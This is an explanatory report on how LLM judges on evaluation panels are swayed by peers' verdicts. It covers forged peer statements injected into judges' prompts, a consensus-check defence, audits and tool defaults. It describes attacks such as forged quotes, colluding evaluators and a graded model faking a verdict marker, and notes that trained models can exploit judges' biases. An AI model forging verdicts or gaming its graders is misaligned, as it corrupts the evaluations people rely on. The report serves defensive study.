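The repair rates alone don't measure the benefit of the statements, because a judge that reconsiders a hard case will sometimes change its verdict whatever it reads, and some right verdicts also became wrong. Subtracting these from the repaired verdicts left a net gain of 1.05 percentage points for real peer statements, with a 95% interval from −0.66 to 2.78. The judge's own statements had a net effect of −0.15 points. Only the outside model's statements produced a gain unlikely to be due to chance, and that gain was 1.89 points.

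Peer statements were correct 18.9 percentage points more often when judges kept a right verdict than when they abandoned one. For the judge's own statements, the gap was 26.4 points. Shu treats these gaps as evidence of anchoring, but difficult images could explain part of them. Judges will make more mistakes on the probe question and have less stable verdicts when an image is hard to read, even if they ignore the quote. The gaps also don't show how much of the shift was justified.

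These two conditions differ both in what the quote says and in who is named as its source. To separate the two, Shu showed each judge its own statement again, word for word, but labelled it as another panel member's. Among 4,212 verdicts that were right at first, the share that became wrong was 0.17 percentage points lower with the new label, a difference of about seven verdicts (95% interval for the change: −0.68 to 0.35 points).

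Shu calls this pattern "source-blind anchoring". A source-blind judge gives a statement about the same weight whether the prompt attributes it to the judge itself or to a peer. That makes forgery easier, because a forger doesn't have to imitate the judge's voice.

The result is compatible with the evidence that names matter, because "Claude" has a reputation, while "another panel member" gives no information about the source's accuracy. The agents that Choi and colleagues tested responded to labels for self and peer, but they had to choose between two conflicting opinions. Shu's judges read only one statement, so they had less reason to consider its source.

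The test also used only the judge's own statements, which it would probably find plausible from anyone. The −0.17 is an average over seven judges, so it could hide opposite reactions like those Guerra and colleagues found among their judges.

### Forged statements and real mistakes

Shu made the forgeries by having a model outside the panel write short, confident and plausible but factually wrong responses to the probe questions. Each one appeared in the prompt as another panel member's independent judgement. To insert a forgery, an attacker would need to change the text that the program passes to a judge, for example through compromised software or an untrusted agent earlier in the process. Shu doesn't claim that someone who only writes the answer under evaluation could insert one.

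The table shows how often a wrong statement overturned a verdict that had been right.

| Source of the wrong statement | VL-RewardBench | RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| A real panel member | 23.6% of 502 verdicts | 12.5% of 38 verdicts |
| A forger | 35.4% of 4,168 verdicts | 33.2% of 500 verdicts |

Forged statements overturned right verdicts 1.50 times as often as real mistakes did on VL-RewardBench and 2.66 times as often on RLAIF-V. The second ratio is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.05 to 6.86, because real mistakes overturned only about five verdicts there. All seven judges were vulnerable, with forgeries overturning between 17.1% and 47.9% of each judge's right verdicts. A stronger version of the attack did 1.28 times as much damage, so these rates are not an upper limit.

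A forged statement does no more harm than a real one with the same words and label, because the judge receives an identical prompt in both cases. But a forger can choose the words and make every statement wrong.

The forged statements and the real mistakes differed in ways that could affect the ratio. The forged statements were deliberately concise and confident, while the real mistakes took whatever form the judges gave them. The real mistakes also probably came more often from difficult items, where right verdicts are easier to overturn. This would make them look more harmful than they would on average items, so a matched comparison could produce a larger or smaller ratio.

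The answer key for the probe questions is also uncertain because models produced it. In an audit of part of the key, people agreed with it 69.8% of the time and another model only 46.0%. Some of the real "mistakes" may therefore have been correct, which would make real mistakes seem less damaging than they are.

The net change in accuracy is a better guide to the size of the threat because it cancels out random changes in a judge's verdicts. A judge asked twice would, on average, switch about as many verdicts from right to wrong as from wrong to right. On VL-RewardBench, forged wrong statements lowered accuracy by 20.3 points, while real peer statements, most of which were presumably correct, raised it by 0.42 points.

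### Checking a quote against the blind majority

Shu proposes a defence called panel-consensus verification, which compares each quote with what the other judges said before they could influence one another. Suppose judge A is about to read a quote claiming that the seller is counting coins. The program looks up the blind responses of the other six judges and finds that five said she was weighing apples. The quote contradicts the majority, so the program discards it and keeps A's blind verdict. If the majority had also said "coins", the program would have used the verdict A gave after reading the quote.

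On VL-RewardBench, this check blocked 84.9% of the forged wrong statements and rejected 4.9% of the correct statements from real peers. The net harm from forgeries fell from 20.3 to 0.5 points. With real peer statements, the net gain rose from 0.42 to 1.91 points, but the increase could be due to chance.

These figures exclude a judge's own response from the majority used to check the quote it receives. When Shu included that response, the check seemed slightly better, blocking 87.0% of forgeries and rejecting 3.8% of correct peer statements. The check should also exclude the response of the judge being quoted, because a real quote always matches its author's response.

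Shu also reports that the check rejected 15.1% of the forged statements that were correct. This and the 84.9% add up to 100%, as do the corresponding figures from the earlier calculation (87.0% and 13.0%). We would expect this if the majority was right on 84.9% of items, because the check accepts wrong statements and rejects correct ones when the majority is wrong. The check is therefore about as accurate as the panel's blind majority.

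This also explains how the harm could fall by 97.5% when 15.1% of forgeries still got through. Those forgeries agreed with a wrong majority, so they mostly appeared on items that the judges already found difficult. Many of the blind verdicts on those items were probably wrong already, which left fewer correct verdicts for the forgeries to overturn.

The check is probably less effective against honest mistakes. It accepted 95.1% of correct peer statements, so the majority was usually right when the peer was. Suppose that real peers are right 80% of the time and that the majority is right 84.9% of the time on the same items. When a peer is wrong, the majority must then be right in only

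(0.849 − 0.80 × 0.951) / 0.20 = 0.44

or 44% of cases. The check would catch fewer than half of the peers' honest mistakes, because the items that mislead one judge often mislead the others. The 80% is an assumption, and the two groups of statements didn't cover exactly the same items, so this is only a rough estimate.

Panel-consensus verification should be compared with two simpler defences. The first is to show judges no quotes, which by definition has a net effect of zero. Panel-consensus verification does better than that only if real peer statements are useful, and Shu's evidence that they are is inconclusive. The second is to check whether the supposed author made the quoted statement, which the program can do because it already has every judge's real blind response. This would expose a forgery even if most of the panel agreed with it, and it wouldn't reject a real but unpopular opinion.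 But it wouldn't catch honest mistakes, and, like panel-consensus verification, it depends on an attacker being unable to alter the records.

### Correct dissenters, shared errors and repeated forgeries

The check rejected only 4.9% of correct peer statements, but these may be especially valuable because in each case one judge was right and most of the others were wrong. Another correct statement adds little when the majority is already right, but these could have changed the result.

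Studies of other tasks suggest that dissenting models are fairly often right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026), three different models debated questions from six benchmarks. When they disagreed, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. Overturning the majority in exactly those cases would have raised accuracy by 10 points. A small program trained on features of the debates was right in 81.2% of the cases where it overturned the majority. A language model asked to do the same recovered more correct minority answers, but overturned so many correct majorities that overall accuracy fell.

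Panels of judges can lose correct dissent in the same way as those problem-solving models. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines fact-checking panels of three judges, which sometimes declare a claim true or false when the evidence conflicts. In almost half of these errors, one judge had correctly reported the conflict, but the other two outvoted it. There were fewer than 30 such errors, so the exact share is uncertain.

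A program could send a disputed quote for further checking instead of discarding it. Similarly, in fact-checking, *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates the risk that a panel will agree on a false claim, and uses the estimate to decide when the judges should consult trusted references. Further checking could show that a lone dissenter was right, but it requires a reference that is more reliable than the panel.

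The majority check doesn't protect against an error that most of the panel shares. A quote that repeats the error passes the check, and any judge that had avoided the error then reads what looks like independent confirmation of it. More capable judges don't necessarily solve this. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

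Several forged statements could also defeat the check if the program mistook them for blind responses, because they would then help form the majority that is supposed to expose them. Colluding evaluators could exploit the same weakness. Shu acknowledges the risk of coordinated forgeries but doesn't test it, and all the results come from a simulation.

The effect of panel size is also untested. A panel of seven has six other judges who can check a quote, but a panel of three has only two, and one of them may be the judge being quoted. If that judge is left out, a single judge decides whether the quote is credible.

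### What a changed verdict costs in training

In most real systems with documented designs, judges grade separately, so there is no quoted verdict to forge. For example, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a system for producing evidence under the European Union's code of practice for AI, in which GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score each response independently. Two human raters, also working blind, agreed with the judges about as well as with each other. But these systems show what could go wrong if developers let judges read each other's verdicts, or if verdicts changed for any other reason.

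When verdicts serve as rewards, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) offers a simple way to measure how much useful information is left after errors. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the judge rewards, and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer earns a reward with probability 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one with probability ρ⁺, so the difference that training can use is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

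A judge that gives the correct verdict on 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones has a J of 0.8. If forged quotes overturned 35.4% of its correct verdicts and fixed none of its incorrect ones, it would be correct only 58.1% of the time and J would fall to about 0.16. The model would still learn in the right direction, but from a much weaker signal. If J fell below zero, wrong answers would get more reward than right ones. This is only an illustration, since Shu's judges compared pairs of answers and some of their incorrect verdicts became correct.

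The pattern of errors also matters, because a model can learn which property of an answer triggers a judge's consistent errors and exploit it, but it can't exploit random errors. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that training can amplify even small consistent biases. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) cites evidence that an imbalance between wrongly rewarded and wrongly rejected answers can cause severe mode collapse, in which a model's answers become much less varied.

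Peer influence can turn one judge's quirk into a bias shared by the whole panel. Suppose judge C gives an extra point to any answer with a long list of references, and A and B don't. If they all grade without seeing each other's scores, the list raises the panel's mean by a third of a point. If A and B read C's score and move halfway towards it, the list raises the mean by two thirds of a point, so the model has twice the incentive to add references.

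Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models*, used a panel of this kind to train three small models on each other's scores. Each judge rated a response from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as correctness and coherence, and the program divided the total by 25. It used a response as a good example only if the mean score was at least 0.85. Each round of training used about 300,000 samples. After training, the average score on fifteen benchmarks rose from 48% to 57%, so peer scores can be useful.

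With a fixed cut-off, though, a small shift can decide what the models learn from. Suppose three judges score a response 0.88, 0.88 and 0.80. The mean is 0.853, so the response qualifies. If the third judge lowers one of its five ratings by one point, its score falls to 0.76, the mean falls to 0.84 and the response no longer qualifies. A small shift upward could let a bad response in, and the models would then learn to imitate it.

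The method in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) depends even more directly on agreement. It trains a model only on those of its solutions whose final answer matches the consensus of other models. This raised the model's score on a maths benchmark by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 when training used the true answers and 1.5 when it used the model's own most common answer. Each figure comes from a single training run. The result is encouraging as long as the peers make different mistakes from the model, but if peer influence led them to a wrong consensus, training would reward the wrong answer and discard correct solutions.

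### What it costs in filters and release decisions

Developers also use panels to prepare training data for content filters. For *ExpGuard* (2026), three language models labelled each example as harmless or as one of 13 kinds of harm. The developers kept an example only if at least two models chose the same category, which removed 4.8% of the specialised examples. If one model had copied another's wrong label, the example would have been kept on the basis of only one independent judgement. The filter would then have learned the mistake and could have repeated it on every similar message.

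When judges check a product before release, the harm a changed verdict can do depends on how the verdicts are combined. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses judges to check new products before launch and to help decide whether to ship changes. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 evaluators, each looking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a crisis or making a false claim. Most of the evaluators run the same judge three to five times. A response fails only if every run fails it, so the program stops at the first run that passes it.

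This rule protects the company well against false alarms, because a good response fails only if all five runs are mistaken. Together with better rubrics and a better choice of judge models, it raised the share of flags that pointed to real problems from 0.6% to 48.9%, and the evaluators still caught all 570 deliberately severe failures in a test set. But a single mistaken pass is enough to clear a bad response. If each of the five runs independently has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a bad response, the response will get through 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

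Even a false alarm takes staff time to investigate. In an earlier incident at MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to establish that the change was in the judge rather than in the product.

Published safety grades can also be sensitive to small shifts. *AILuminate* (2025), from the standards group MLCommons, describes a benchmark in which a jury of evaluator models decides whether a system's responses violate a safety policy. The system receives a single grade from Poor to Excellent, meant to help people answer questions such as "Should I release this system?" Most grades depend on the system's violation rate divided by that of a reference system. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns a "Very Good", and a ratio above 0.5 and up to 1.5 earns a "Good".

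If the reference system's violation rate is 2%, a system with a rate of 1% barely earns a "Very Good". If the evaluators wrongly flagged ten more of every 10,000 of its responses, its rate would rise to 1.1% and its grade would fall to "Good". MLCommons identifies evaluator error as the largest source of uncertainty it observed and says that the margin of error can span several grades. A general bias towards flagging responses partly cancels out because it also raises the reference system's rate, but a forged judgement that affected only one system wouldn't.

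*Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026) proposes a panel of judges to check models for fraud and money-laundering investigations before they go into use. When the judges disagree or have low confidence, a person reviews the case, and the result is added to the known-answer items for later tests. The paper doesn't report how well the judges perform. If the judges could read each other's verdicts, one persuasive mistake might lead them to agree, and the case wouldn't reach the human reviewer who could correct it.

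## Testing a panel for peer influence and deciding who sees what

Anyone who runs a panel can measure whether its judges do better or worse when they read one another's judgements. The test requires two passes over items with known answers.

### The blind-then-informed audit

The audit borrows its logic from the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, with real peers in place of invented ones:

1. Each judge grades every item blind, and the program saves the verdicts before any judge sees another's.
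2. In a fresh conversation, each judge grades the same items again with its peers' judgements in the prompt, in the form the real system would use.
3. The program keeps both verdicts instead of overwriting the first.
4. For each judge, the developer compares both verdicts with the answer key and counts how many broke and how many the judge repaired.

The fresh conversation matters because a judge that can see its own first verdict may stick to it. If the real system shows judges their earlier verdicts, the audit should show them too.

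Here is a possible result for one judge and 400 items:

| | Right after exposure | Wrong after exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when blind | 280 | 40 | 320 |
| Wrong when blind | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 310 | 90 | 400 |

Exposure lowers the judge's accuracy from 80% to 77.5%, but 70 of its verdicts (17.5%) change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

McNemar's test checks whether the net loss could be luck. It uses only the 70 changed verdicts, which should split about evenly if exposure has no net effect. With b broken and c repaired verdicts, the statistic is

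(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 30)² / (40 + 30) = 100/70 = 1.43

The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the net effect runs from a loss of 6.6 points to a gain of 1.6, so we can't tell from this audit whether exposure helps or harms this judge.

If the true loss is 2.5 points and verdicts change as often as they did here, an audit needs a larger sample, about 2,200 items, for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 4,000 items, the margin of error would shrink to about 1.3 points either way. About one verdict in six would still change, however many items the audit used.

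The net figure doesn't show this. Ten broken verdicts and no repairs would also give a net loss of 2.5 points, but McNemar's statistic would then be 100/10, or 10, which is strong evidence of harm. Broken and repaired verdicts partly cancel out in a model's average score on a leaderboard, but not in a content filter, where each changed verdict blocks or releases a particular message.

The net figure also depends on how accurate the judge was when blind, so peer judgements that help a weak judge can harm a strong one. This judge corrected 37.5% of its wrong verdicts and changed only 12.5% of its right ones to wrong, but it started with four times as many right ones, so it lost more than it gained. With the same two rates, a judge that was right on only 60% of items when blind would gain 7.5 points.

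Some of the 70 changes may have nothing to do with the peers. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that judges' ratings agreed poorly across repeated runs of the same prompt. The audit therefore needs a second blind pass as a control. If that pass breaks 22 verdicts and repairs 22, exposure to peers accounts for about 26 of the 70 changes, roughly 18 broken and 8 repaired.

It also helps to split the changed verdicts by whether the peers were right. If nearly all the changes from right to wrong followed wrong peers, and nearly all the changes from wrong to right followed right ones, the judge is following its peers, and exposure to better peers would be worthwhile. If the judge drops correct verdicts just as often when its peers are right, the longer prompt may be distracting it.

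Each judge needs its own table, because two judges that shift in opposite directions can look stable on average. But testing more judges makes a false positive more likely. If exposure has no net effect on any of seven judges, the chance that at least one judge's statistic exceeds 3.84 is still about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷), so a large panel needs a stricter threshold.

### What each choice costs

Even if the audit shows that exposure helps, a developer still has to decide whether the benefit justifies the extra calls. For example, three judges might evaluate 1,000 items and disagree on 30% of them.

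| Choice | Model calls | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure | 3,000 | 0 |
| Exposure on every item | 6,000 | 0 |
| Exposure only on disagreement | 3,900 | 0 |
| Reasons without scores, only on disagreement | 3,900 to 4,800 | 0 |
| A person decides the disagreements | 3,000 | 300 |

The higher figure for reasons without scores includes 900 calls to a model that removes the verdict from each written reason. The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost, because prompts that quote other judges are longer.

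Exposing judges to one another only when they disagree saves many calls in this example, but it saves a smaller share on a large panel. Kohli's nine judges would have needed a second round for 681 of their 1,000 MNLI items. That makes about 15,100 calls in total, compared with 18,000 for exposing every judge on every item. An ordinary test set, with fewer items that divide people, would probably need fewer calls. The second round would also have missed 29 items on which all nine judges gave the same wrong label, about a tenth of the majority's errors. A person can at least estimate how common such errors are by checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

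A second round can give judges a trusted reference instead of each other's verdicts. In *JuryProbe*, the same judges assess a risky claim again with the reference in the prompt, and nothing else about the procedure changes. Both kinds of second round take the same number of calls, but this one also requires finding a reference. Where a good one exists, it is the better use of those calls, because it can correct an error that all the judges share.

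Sharing judges' reasons without their scores is appealing because another judge can check a claim such as "The study in the third paragraph doesn't exist," whoever wrote it, but can't check a bare "2 out of 5." The evidence for doing this is thin, because Song and colleagues' test of hidden scores also changed the reasons. A reason can also reveal the verdict without stating it.

Removing the names attached to reasons may also help. In a follow-up test, Guerra and colleagues gave agents the same claims with and without names. Judges who saw only the agents' final answers rated those answers 0.07 to 0.15 points lower, on a five-point scale, when the claims were attributed to named people. Repeating a claim six times without names made almost no difference. The effect is small and was measured in agents that answer questions, so it may not carry over to judges.

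Human decisions cost the most per case, and people can be influenced too. Guerra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's ratings shifted when they could see a previous rating. The person should therefore judge the case before seeing the panel's decision.

If judges read quoted verdicts, the program should confirm who made them or compare them with the blind votes, as Shu's panel-consensus verification does.

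### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, faced similar choices with human experts in the 1950s and 1960s. They wanted experts to learn from one another without the pressure of a meeting, so they developed the Delphi method, a series of questionnaires with "controlled opinion feedback" in between (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*).

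Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three basic features of the Delphi method. Participants give their opinions individually, and nobody learns who holds which opinion. Between rounds, they receive feedback on the group's answers, usually as summary statistics. The group's final answer is also a statistic, so participants never have to agree on a wording or a number. INFORMS's photograph from the RAND archives, *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*, shows participants seated in separate cubicles to keep their answers independent.

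*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four rounds. Anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers has to defend it or reconsider.

Suppose five judges score an answer 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5, so the median is 2 and the middle half of the scores runs from 2 to 3. The judges that gave 1 and 5 explain their scores or change them. All five then see the median, the range and the anonymous explanations, and score the answer again. After the last round, the program reports the median.

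Most of this is easy to do with language models, which can work separately and anonymously at little cost. But Delphi has the same weakness as the discussions among judges, which is that agreement doesn't show accuracy. Dalkey reports only that opinions usually converged from round to round. Sackman (1974) concluded in *Delphi Assessment* that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that more rigorous questionnaires should replace it for everything except informal exploration.

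Asking only the outliers for reasons also favours the majority. If the answer repeats a myth and deserves a 1, the one judge that noticed has to defend its score, while the judges that gave 2 and 3 do not. Requiring reasons from everyone would be fairer. The median is also a visible peer judgement, so it can anchor the scores in the next round.

In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) at RAND studied the effect of supplying relevant facts between rounds, as well as percentiles of the group's answers. Giving judges a reference is more like supplying facts than supplying percentiles.

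### Escalating a case without showing the verdict

A judge can also hand over a hard case without influencing the next judge. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a cheap judge and accepts its verdict only if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise a stronger judge decides, without seeing the first verdict. If even the last judge isn't confident, the system gives no verdict. The judges in the experiments were, in order, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, and they compared pairs of summaries or chatbot answers.

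The method depends on a good measure of confidence. The obvious measures, such as the probability a judge assigns to its own verdict, gave values that were far too high. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge up to five times, each time with a few examples of a different person's preferences, and ask it to predict that person's choice. They call these prompts "simulated annotators". If the five runs give answer A probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.70, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.75, the average.

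On one set of chatbot answers, this reduced the typical gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095. Jung and colleagues credit the simulation of different people's preferences. But when they replaced the preferences in the examples with random ones, the gap still fell to 0.113, which is about 85% of the original improvement. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over several prompts that contain examples, regardless of the preferences in them.

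To set the threshold, they use a calibration set, usually 500 comparisons with human labels. They start with a very high threshold and lower it step by step. At each step, they count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above the threshold and calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. They stop lowering the threshold before the bound exceeds the user's limit.

Suppose the limit on disagreement is 10% and the user accepts a 10% risk that the threshold is too low. At one threshold, a judge is confident on 200 comparisons and disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper bound is just under 9%, so this threshold is acceptable. At the next lower threshold, the judge is confident on 260 comparisons and disagrees on 21, or 8.1%. This rate is still under the limit, but its upper bound is about 10.7%, so the search stops and the user keeps the previous threshold.

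The bound makes a large difference in practice. The table shows results on Chatbot Arena comparisons with a target of 85% agreement, over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets.

| Method | Comparisons judged | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set without the upper bound | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, thresholds set with the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

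GPT-4-turbo handled only 17.5% of the cases that the three judges decided, but with five simulated annotators, the system cost 2.85 times as much in OpenAI fees as having GPT-4-turbo judge everything once. With one simulated annotator, it cost about a third less than GPT-4-turbo alone and still judged 60.9% of the comparisons.

The guarantee is that, unless the calibration set is a bad one (an accepted risk of 10% here), the system's verdicts will match the human label at least 85% of the time on the cases it judges. Out of 1,000 comparisons, it would judge about 632 and could disagree with people on up to 95 of those. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 368, any single verdict, or any particular subject, where agreement could be much lower than average. It also covers only agreement with people, who may be wrong.

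The proof assumes that the calibration cases come from the same source as the cases the system will judge. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The system still reached each target in more than 90% of runs, though it judged slightly fewer cases. A new subject or language could be a bigger change, and the system would need to be recalibrated after any update to the judge model or its prompt.

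Peer influence can break the guarantee in the same way. If a developer calibrates blind judges and later adds other judges' verdicts to their prompts, the old thresholds no longer apply. The developer would have to calibrate again with real peer verdicts in the prompts, and even then the guarantee would not cover forged verdicts.

### How many human labels judges can save

All these checks require human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can replace at most half of these labels if it is no more accurate than the model it grades.

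Some methods correct a judge's average with a small set of human labels. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People grade 500 similar answers and pass 75% of them, while the judge passes 81% of the same 500. The judge's pass rate is therefore 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 74%. This removes the bias on average, and the remaining question is how much the judge's 10,000 verdicts improve on using the 500 human labels alone.

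The answer depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With n human labels and unlimited judge verdicts, the best unbiased method is as precise as

n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels alone. The formula applies to methods that treat the judge as a black box and choose the answers for human grading at random. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model is right, and at least half the time. The 500 labels are then worth at most 1,000.

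The actual saving can be much smaller. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time, and a judge might be right in 90% of its verdicts on that model. If the judge's errors are split evenly between wrongful passes and wrongful fails, ρ² is only about 0.20. With the judge's verdicts, 500 human labels are then worth about 620, so the judge saves only about a fifth of the labels.

A good judge can help more when judging is easier than answering. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit rises from two to four times the human labels. This is plausible when the judge has a reference answer. In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, which used models from 2024 and earlier, the gain stayed below a factor of two in nearly every case. The main exception came from leading models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

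The limit also explains why uncorrected verdicts are risky for ranking the newest models. Suppose a judge is right on 84% of two-option questions, and two better models are right on all of those plus some of the rest, reaching 92% and 96%. If we grade the models against the judge's answers, the first scores 92%, because it agrees with the judge on the 84% they both get right and the 8% they both get wrong. The second shares the judge's mistake on only 4% of questions, so it scores 88% and ranks lower even though it is more accurate.

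The proof treats the judge as a source of pass-or-fail verdicts, so it also applies to a panel's majority vote. Adding judges or letting them confer can increase the saving only if the combined verdict tracks the truth more closely. A method that makes additional assumptions about the judge might also do better, if those assumptions hold. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this by including the judge's rates of correct and mistaken passes in the estimate.

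Dorner and colleagues also point out that if a judge abstains more often on one model's answers than on another's, comparing the models only on the judged cases can be unfair. In Jung and colleagues' data, people agreed with each other less on the cases the system left undecided (81.5%, compared with 90.2% on the rest), so those cases were not a random sample. People should grade at least some of the undecided cases before anyone uses the results to rank models.

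### What current tools do by default

Developers often build panels with ready-made software, which already includes choices about what each judge sees. In Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, each model on a panel grades independently, and a grade wins only if more than half of the panel returns it, according to the institute's *Model Grading*. If one of three judges passes an answer, one fails it and the third gives an unreadable reply, the answer gets no grade. Inspect stores the individual votes, so a developer can look for disagreements later.

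By default, a judge in Inspect gets the original question, the final answer, the grading criterion and the instructions. It doesn't see the rest of the conversation unless the developer turns on that option. Turning it on can accidentally expose the judge to peer influence, because a conversation between several agents may contain their verdicts on each other's work.

By default, Inspect has the model under evaluation grade itself if the developer doesn't name a judge. A setting can make the program stop with an error instead.

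Inspect also has a partial defence against forgery. It puts a new random code on the markers around each part of the prompt and instructs the judge to treat any marker without the code as ordinary text. A model that writes a fake end to its answer, followed by a fake verdict, can't know the code. But a sentence such as "two other judges passed this answer" needs no marker, so the defence against it depends on the judge obeying the instruction to treat the answer as material to grade.

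UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* describes a function that runs several graders in order and, by default, stops when one gives full marks. It resembles the method of Jung and colleagues, except that this default ignores the grader's confidence. A lenient grader placed first could therefore pass many bad answers that later graders would have caught. The documentation recommends starting with a check that rarely passes wrong answers, such as an exact match.

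Two other tools combine results after the judges have finished. Microsoft's guide *Grader* describes a panel feature in which each model gives one independent verdict, and the program takes the mean unless the developer chooses a majority vote. OpenAI's *Grader Models* describes a tool that combines several graders' outputs with a formula.

A developer can do the blind-then-informed audit in Inspect without new software by running the panel once, copying its votes into each item's data, and running it again with a template that includes the votes. Fixing the judges' settings first is worthwhile because, as UK AISI warns, many providers use random sampling by default, so borderline grades can change between runs. UK AISI adds that setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always eliminate it.

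### What a report should disclose

Guerra and colleagues recommend that evaluations report what each judge saw, give results for each judge separately, and check the rating scale against answers of known quality. For a panel, a reader would need the following details about each judge:

- The exact model version, its settings and the date, since a provider may change a model behind the same name.
- The full prompt, including the rubric and any reference answer.
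- Whether the judge saw the author's name, the earlier conversation or its own previous verdict.
- Which peer judgements it saw, with their order and source labels, and whether they included scores, reasons or both.
- Whether those peers had judged blind, and how the program confirmed that the quotes were theirs.
- Whether it saw peer judgements on every item or only after a disagreement.
- Its accuracy on known-answer items before and after exposure, with the numbers of broken and repaired verdicts and the result of a repeated blind pass.
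- How the program handled unreadable replies and abstentions, and which verdict counted towards the final result.

A brief entry on exposure for the judge in the 400-item example might state that the judge saw two anonymous scores on every item, that 40 of its verdicts got worse and 30 improved, and that the published result uses its blind verdicts.
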